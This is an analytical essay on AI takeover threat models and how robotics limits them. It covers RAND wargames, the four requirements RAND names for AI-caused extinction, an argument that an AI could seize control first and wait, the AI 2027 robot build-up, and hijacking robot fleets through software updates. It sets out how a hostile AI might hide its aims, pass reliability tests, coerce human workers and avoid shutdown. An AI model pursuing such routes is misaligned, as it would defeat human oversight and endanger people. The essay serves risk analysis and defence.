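The mildest outcome is serious disruption, in which AI systems interrupt essential services or misuse connected machines until people regain control. This falls short of a takeover but could lead to one. In the next outcome, AI systems gain lasting control while people still do the physical work. The most extreme outcome is human extinction, after which AI systems keep operating without people.

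| Grade | Physical abilities needed | Must machines work in unstructured places? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption | Access to vehicles, pumps and other equipment that networked computers already run | Only as far as that equipment does so today |
| Lasting control | Working data centres and power, and a way to stop people from shutting them down | No, if enough people guard and maintain the equipment |
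| Extinction followed by AI survival | All the mining, manufacturing, building and repair that AI depends on | Yes, unless AI has first rebuilt its industry to avoid such places |

RAND, an American research organisation, has simulated the mildest grade of takeover. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025 with 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials. The participants played senior members of the US National Security Council after a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had begun to take over factories.

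In all four runs, participants questioned whether the United States could shut down the affected machines on a large scale. They did not know which ones were most vulnerable, and they would have needed help from the manufacturers, some of them abroad. Waymo could take thousands of cars off the freeways within days because it still controlled them. Some participants suggested building physical shutdown switches into machines, since an attacker might have compromised the software. The exercise is evidence of how prepared people like the participants feel, but it provides little evidence of how likely an attack is, because the scenario assumed that the AI agents had already spread.

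A lack of dexterous robots offers almost no protection against disruption, because stopping a pump that a computer already controls requires no physical manipulation. Unreliable robots would also hinder an attacker less than a repair business, since an attacker can accept many failures that would ruin the business. People would have to do most of the repairs afterwards, often in damaged places where robots work poorly.

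To keep control, an AI would need electricity, working chips and protection from anyone who wanted to switch it off. People already guard data centres and repair power lines, and they might continue if the AI paid them, persuaded them or controlled the governments they obey. But they could refuse, so the AI's power would depend on their cooperation.

Machines could probably replace guards sooner than repairers, because watching a fence involves far less manipulation than fixing a transformer. Drones, which can keep watch, are also easier to make than humanoid robots. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could be making 100 to 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030 without reaching especially hard limits. For humanoids, they consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable. So an AI might not need human guards while it still needed millions of human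 technicians.

### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Vermeer explains their method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They started from the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, not the collapse of civilisation. They asked whether an AI could cause extinction and left aside whether one would try.

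The team examined nuclear war, pandemics and deliberate climate change. Causing human extinction by any of these means would be very hard, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. A disaster that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that a RAND team examined three scenarios and found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. The team could not rule out extinction from a pandemic, but could not determine whether it was likely. It considered deliberate climate change a true extinction threat, though it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

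The study identifies four things that an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- the aim of doing so
- control of the key physical systems involved
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

The team concluded that an AI lacking even one of these four would fail. Vermeer writes that every scenario would be "immensely challenging to carry out". He also thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

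Robots matter for two of the requirements. To act in the physical world, an AI would need either human helpers or generally capable robots. People could make up for a lack of robots at first, but not after enough of them had died, when the infrastructure that AI depends on today would "almost certainly shut down", according to the report as quoted by The Sociable.

The need for maintenance would be hard to avoid even for an AI that did not care about its own survival. Isolated communities would probably outlast the initial disaster, so the AI would have to keep running long enough to take further action against them after most of its maintenance workers were dead. Those communities would also be in some of the least structured places on Earth.

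The study's approach is better at finding dangers than at ruling them out. Three scenarios cannot cover everything that a much more intelligent AI might invent, and the team acknowledged that an attacker might combine several methods. The study is stronger on what any attempt would require, because an AI would need electricity and repairs whichever method it chose.

### Whether an AI in control could wait

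The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that works on existential risks, replied that the study had focused on the wrong step. People who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about one in 8,000 of the country's nine million inhabitants. The Observatory argues that an AI would similarly need only enough strength to make resistance seem pointless, and that once in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

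This is a good answer to the claim that an AI would need capable robots before it could be dangerous. An AI in control could have people run the power stations and build the machines that would replace them. It could make experts record their tacit knowledge, and it could simplify supply chains before anyone died. The maintenance requirement would then limit when the AI could cause extinction, but not when it could take control.

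The AI would still have to keep some people alive indefinitely if robots never learned to do the last few repairs. But those people's lives under AI rule could be very bad, and they might never regain control.

Waiting is also risky for an AI whose control is insecure. Suppose people have a 5% chance each year of regaining power. The AI would then have a 60% chance of still being in control after ten years, which is roughly Cotra's forecast for self-sufficient AI, but only an 8% chance after fifty years, which is roughly Lee's. If the yearly chance were 1%, the AI would still have a 61% chance of being in control after fifty years. Slow progress in robotics therefore helps people only if they have a realistic way to regain power in the meantime.

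An AI without robots would also lack the manpower that Germany had in the occupied Netherlands. Germany had a large army there, and the occupation still lasted only five years. When Dutch railway workers went on strike in September 1944, the Germans brought in their own staff to run military trains. Without robots, an AI could replace strikers only with other people, who might also refuse.

### The robot build-up in *AI 2027*

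In the version of *AI 2027* that ends in takeover, the AI gains control long before it could survive without people. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027, when few robots exist, and the AI wins influence through good advice and ordinary lobbying. *AI 2027* describes that month as probably the last in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their own future.

The robot build-up starts in 2028. The United States and China, each afraid of the other's weapons, create special economic zones where most regulations do not apply. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high pay. They follow the AI's instructions to convert old factories and build new ones, and most of the new capacity is used to expand capacity further.

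| Date in *AI 2027* | What happens | Comparison with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | Superintelligence arrives and people lose their last good chance to keep control | Requires almost no robots |
| Second half of 2028 | Workers convert factories in special zones | US car plants have taken 6–10 months to convert |
| End of 2028 | The zones make a million robots a month | Denain and Rivière consider 5–10 million humanoids a year plausible two years later |
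| Late 2029 | The zones are full, so governments create more around the world | Requires robots that can build and equip factories |
| Mid-2030 | The AI kills almost everyone and survives | Requires robots that can do every essential repair |

The million robots a month in *AI 2027* amount to 12 million a year. In Denain and Rivière's scenario, demand also jumps at the end of 2027, when factories would be making about 200,000 humanoids a year. If the robots in *AI 2027* were all humanoids, production would have to grow 60-fold in a year. Production grew less than fivefold a year in all the wartime cases that Denain and Rivière compare. Humanoid makers would also need about 24 times as many precision gears as the world now produces, an increase that Denain and Rivière consider plausible by 2030 rather than within a year.

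The comparison is less damaging if many of the machines are simpler. *AI 2027* describes a variety of robots, and the world already made about 49 million drones and wheeled robots in 2025. But most of those fly cameras or vacuum floors, so they could not replace the people who build and repair things. Denain and Rivière also assume ordinary human managers, whereas in *AI 2027* a superintelligence directs everything, which could save time, though how much is unknown.

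*AI 2027* bases its long-run growth forecast partly on biology and partly on car manufacturing. It notes that a car plant produces about its own weight in cars within a year, and suggests that a robot economy might copy itself as quickly. Weight is a poor measure of how fast an economy could copy itself, because a car plant buys its steel, electronics and machine tools from other firms, which would also have to double. Binder's input-output tables include those suppliers and still give a doubling time of about a year once machines do all the work. *AI 2027* basically agrees with Forethought's treatment of the subject, which gives a similar figure. The long-run rate is therefore easier to defend than the speed of the first year.

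If the zones do reach a million robots a month at the end of 2028, and output then doubles every year, they would make about 32 million more robots by mid-2030. If each robot did the work of three people, together they would equal about 95 million workers. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, fewer than that total. But even 95 million might not be enough, because the AI's industry would be far larger than today's by then. The claim that robots could take over every remote mine and damaged substation within two years of the first special zones is more doubtful than these numbers.

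If the robots took two years longer, the extinction in the scenario would move from 2030 to about 2032. Even a ten-year delay would not restore the control people lost in 2027. In the scenario, people trust the AI more with every week it does nothing dramatic, so a longer delay might strengthen its position. The delay would help only if somebody discovered the AI's real aims and could still shut it down.

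### Later dates and a slower plan

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, released *AI 2040*, a new scenario by six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The announcement of *AI 2040* puts superintelligence in 2030 if governments do not intervene, more than two years later than in *AI 2027*.

If superintelligence arrived later, there would already be more robots and robot factories. If humanoid production reached 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 and then doubled every nine months, it would be about two million a year by mid-2030. Reaching 12 million a year would then take a sixfold increase instead of a 60-fold one. That is still a faster increase than in any single year of the wartime cases, but no longer by a wide margin. By delaying superintelligence, the revision therefore makes the robot build-up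 more believable.

The new scenario, "Plan A", is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI research, and superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, training of new models pauses, then resumes under rules that require leading companies to publish their algorithms and provide access to their models. Kokotajlo told Axios that a delay would give society more time to prepare for superintelligence and solve the problems it raises.

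The plan slows AI much more than it slows industry. In a footnote quoted by a reader below the AI Futures Project's announcement, governments negotiate severe limits on robot production, but the world economy still grows by "200x orders of magnitude" in the 2030s, evidently a slip for 200-fold. That would be about 70% a year, more than twice the rate that counts as explosive. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s. Machines would have to do most physical work by then, years before superintelligence.

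This is a bold forecast about robots, and *A short summary of AI 2040*, though enthusiastic about the plan, says its robotics forecasts need more explanation. The plan's authors have answered such doubts by arguing that if companies are close to fully automating AI research, they are probably also close to robots that can build and run power stations, mines and chip factories. One reader with long experience of industrial sites objected that even folding sheet metal is a very hard problem for machine learning, and that permits and logistics would add years. The jump in robot control since GPT-6 Astra supports the authors' argument about software, but it does not shorten the time it takes to build a factory.

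### When the robots come first

Superintelligence comes before most of the robots in *AI 2027* but after them in Plan A. Robots would probably also come first if AI advanced gradually. Astral Codex Ten describes sceptics who expect limits on computing to slow AI while construction times and regulation slow automation. In their view, AI would improve a little and automate part of the economy, and the proceeds would fund further improvements, with the cycle repeating over decades.

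Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case for slow change in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them. Adoption depends on how fast organisations and laws can change. Electric power, for example, took decades to raise productivity substantially, because factories had to change their layout and how they organised work. They expect adoption to be even slower in work where mistakes are dangerous.

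They also distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning what it can actually change in the world. An AI gets power when people connect it to bank accounts, machines or weapons, and those people can demand evidence of reliability before each step. If this is right, no AI will suddenly command millions of robots, because its owners will have tested it for years in less dangerous jobs. However, an AI with hostile aims would have good reason to pass those tests, and replacing the software could make the old evidence out of date.

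*Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a September 2025 RAND paper by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, raises the opposite concern, that an attacker does not have to build any robots if capable ones are already widespread. A single software update could make millions of machines obey a hostile government, criminals or an AI that has escaped human control. The paper is mainly about American national security, but its argument applies to takeover more generally.

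If an AI turned hostile at the end of 2027, there would be perhaps 200,000 humanoid robots in the world, many of them in laboratories and showrooms. Even on Lee's slow forecast, there could be 100 million or more within 20 years of the first fully capable prototype. An AI that turned hostile then would have the robots it needed without building them. A slow build-up gives people longer to prepare, but it also leaves more robots for an attacker to take over unless people use that time to secure them.

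Widespread use of robots could also make people less able to respond to an attack. Vermeer and colleagues warn that trained workers might be scarce afterward if robots had taken over much of the repair work. If a trade with workers spread evenly over 40-year careers stopped training new ones, it would lose a quarter of its members in ten years and half in twenty. Losing the last human repairers would matter even without an attack, because they are part of what makes an AI dependent on people.

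Slow adoption would give governments time to make robots safer, and the RAND paper suggests how. Manufacturers could give each robot only the sensors, strength and computing power its job requires, since a hijacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hijacked humanoid. Robots could accept software updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station, so that nobody could change a whole fleet by radio. A secure channel could also let people direct or stop them. An AI that already controlled the manufacturer might get around some of these measures by putting its own instructions into an authorised update.

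The most valuable robots would be the hardest to restrict. A general-purpose humanoid appeals to buyers because it can do jobs its makers did not plan for, and the same ability makes it more useful to an attacker. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that governments could keep AGI out of robot controllers and allow only software specialised for navigation and particular tasks. But general language models now lead Playground's index of robot control, so this rule could exclude the most capable controllers. Vermeer and colleagues also accept that few, if any, of the broad restrictions would avoid economic costs, and that inspectors would struggle to check so many machines.

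Specialised machines could automate some physical work while leaving an AI dependent on human workers for longer. Many are already cheaper than humanoids for a fixed job, but a robot that can only unload boxes could not maintain a power station. An economy that used such machines where it could, and kept people for the varied repairs, would grow more slowly than one with general-purpose robots everywhere.
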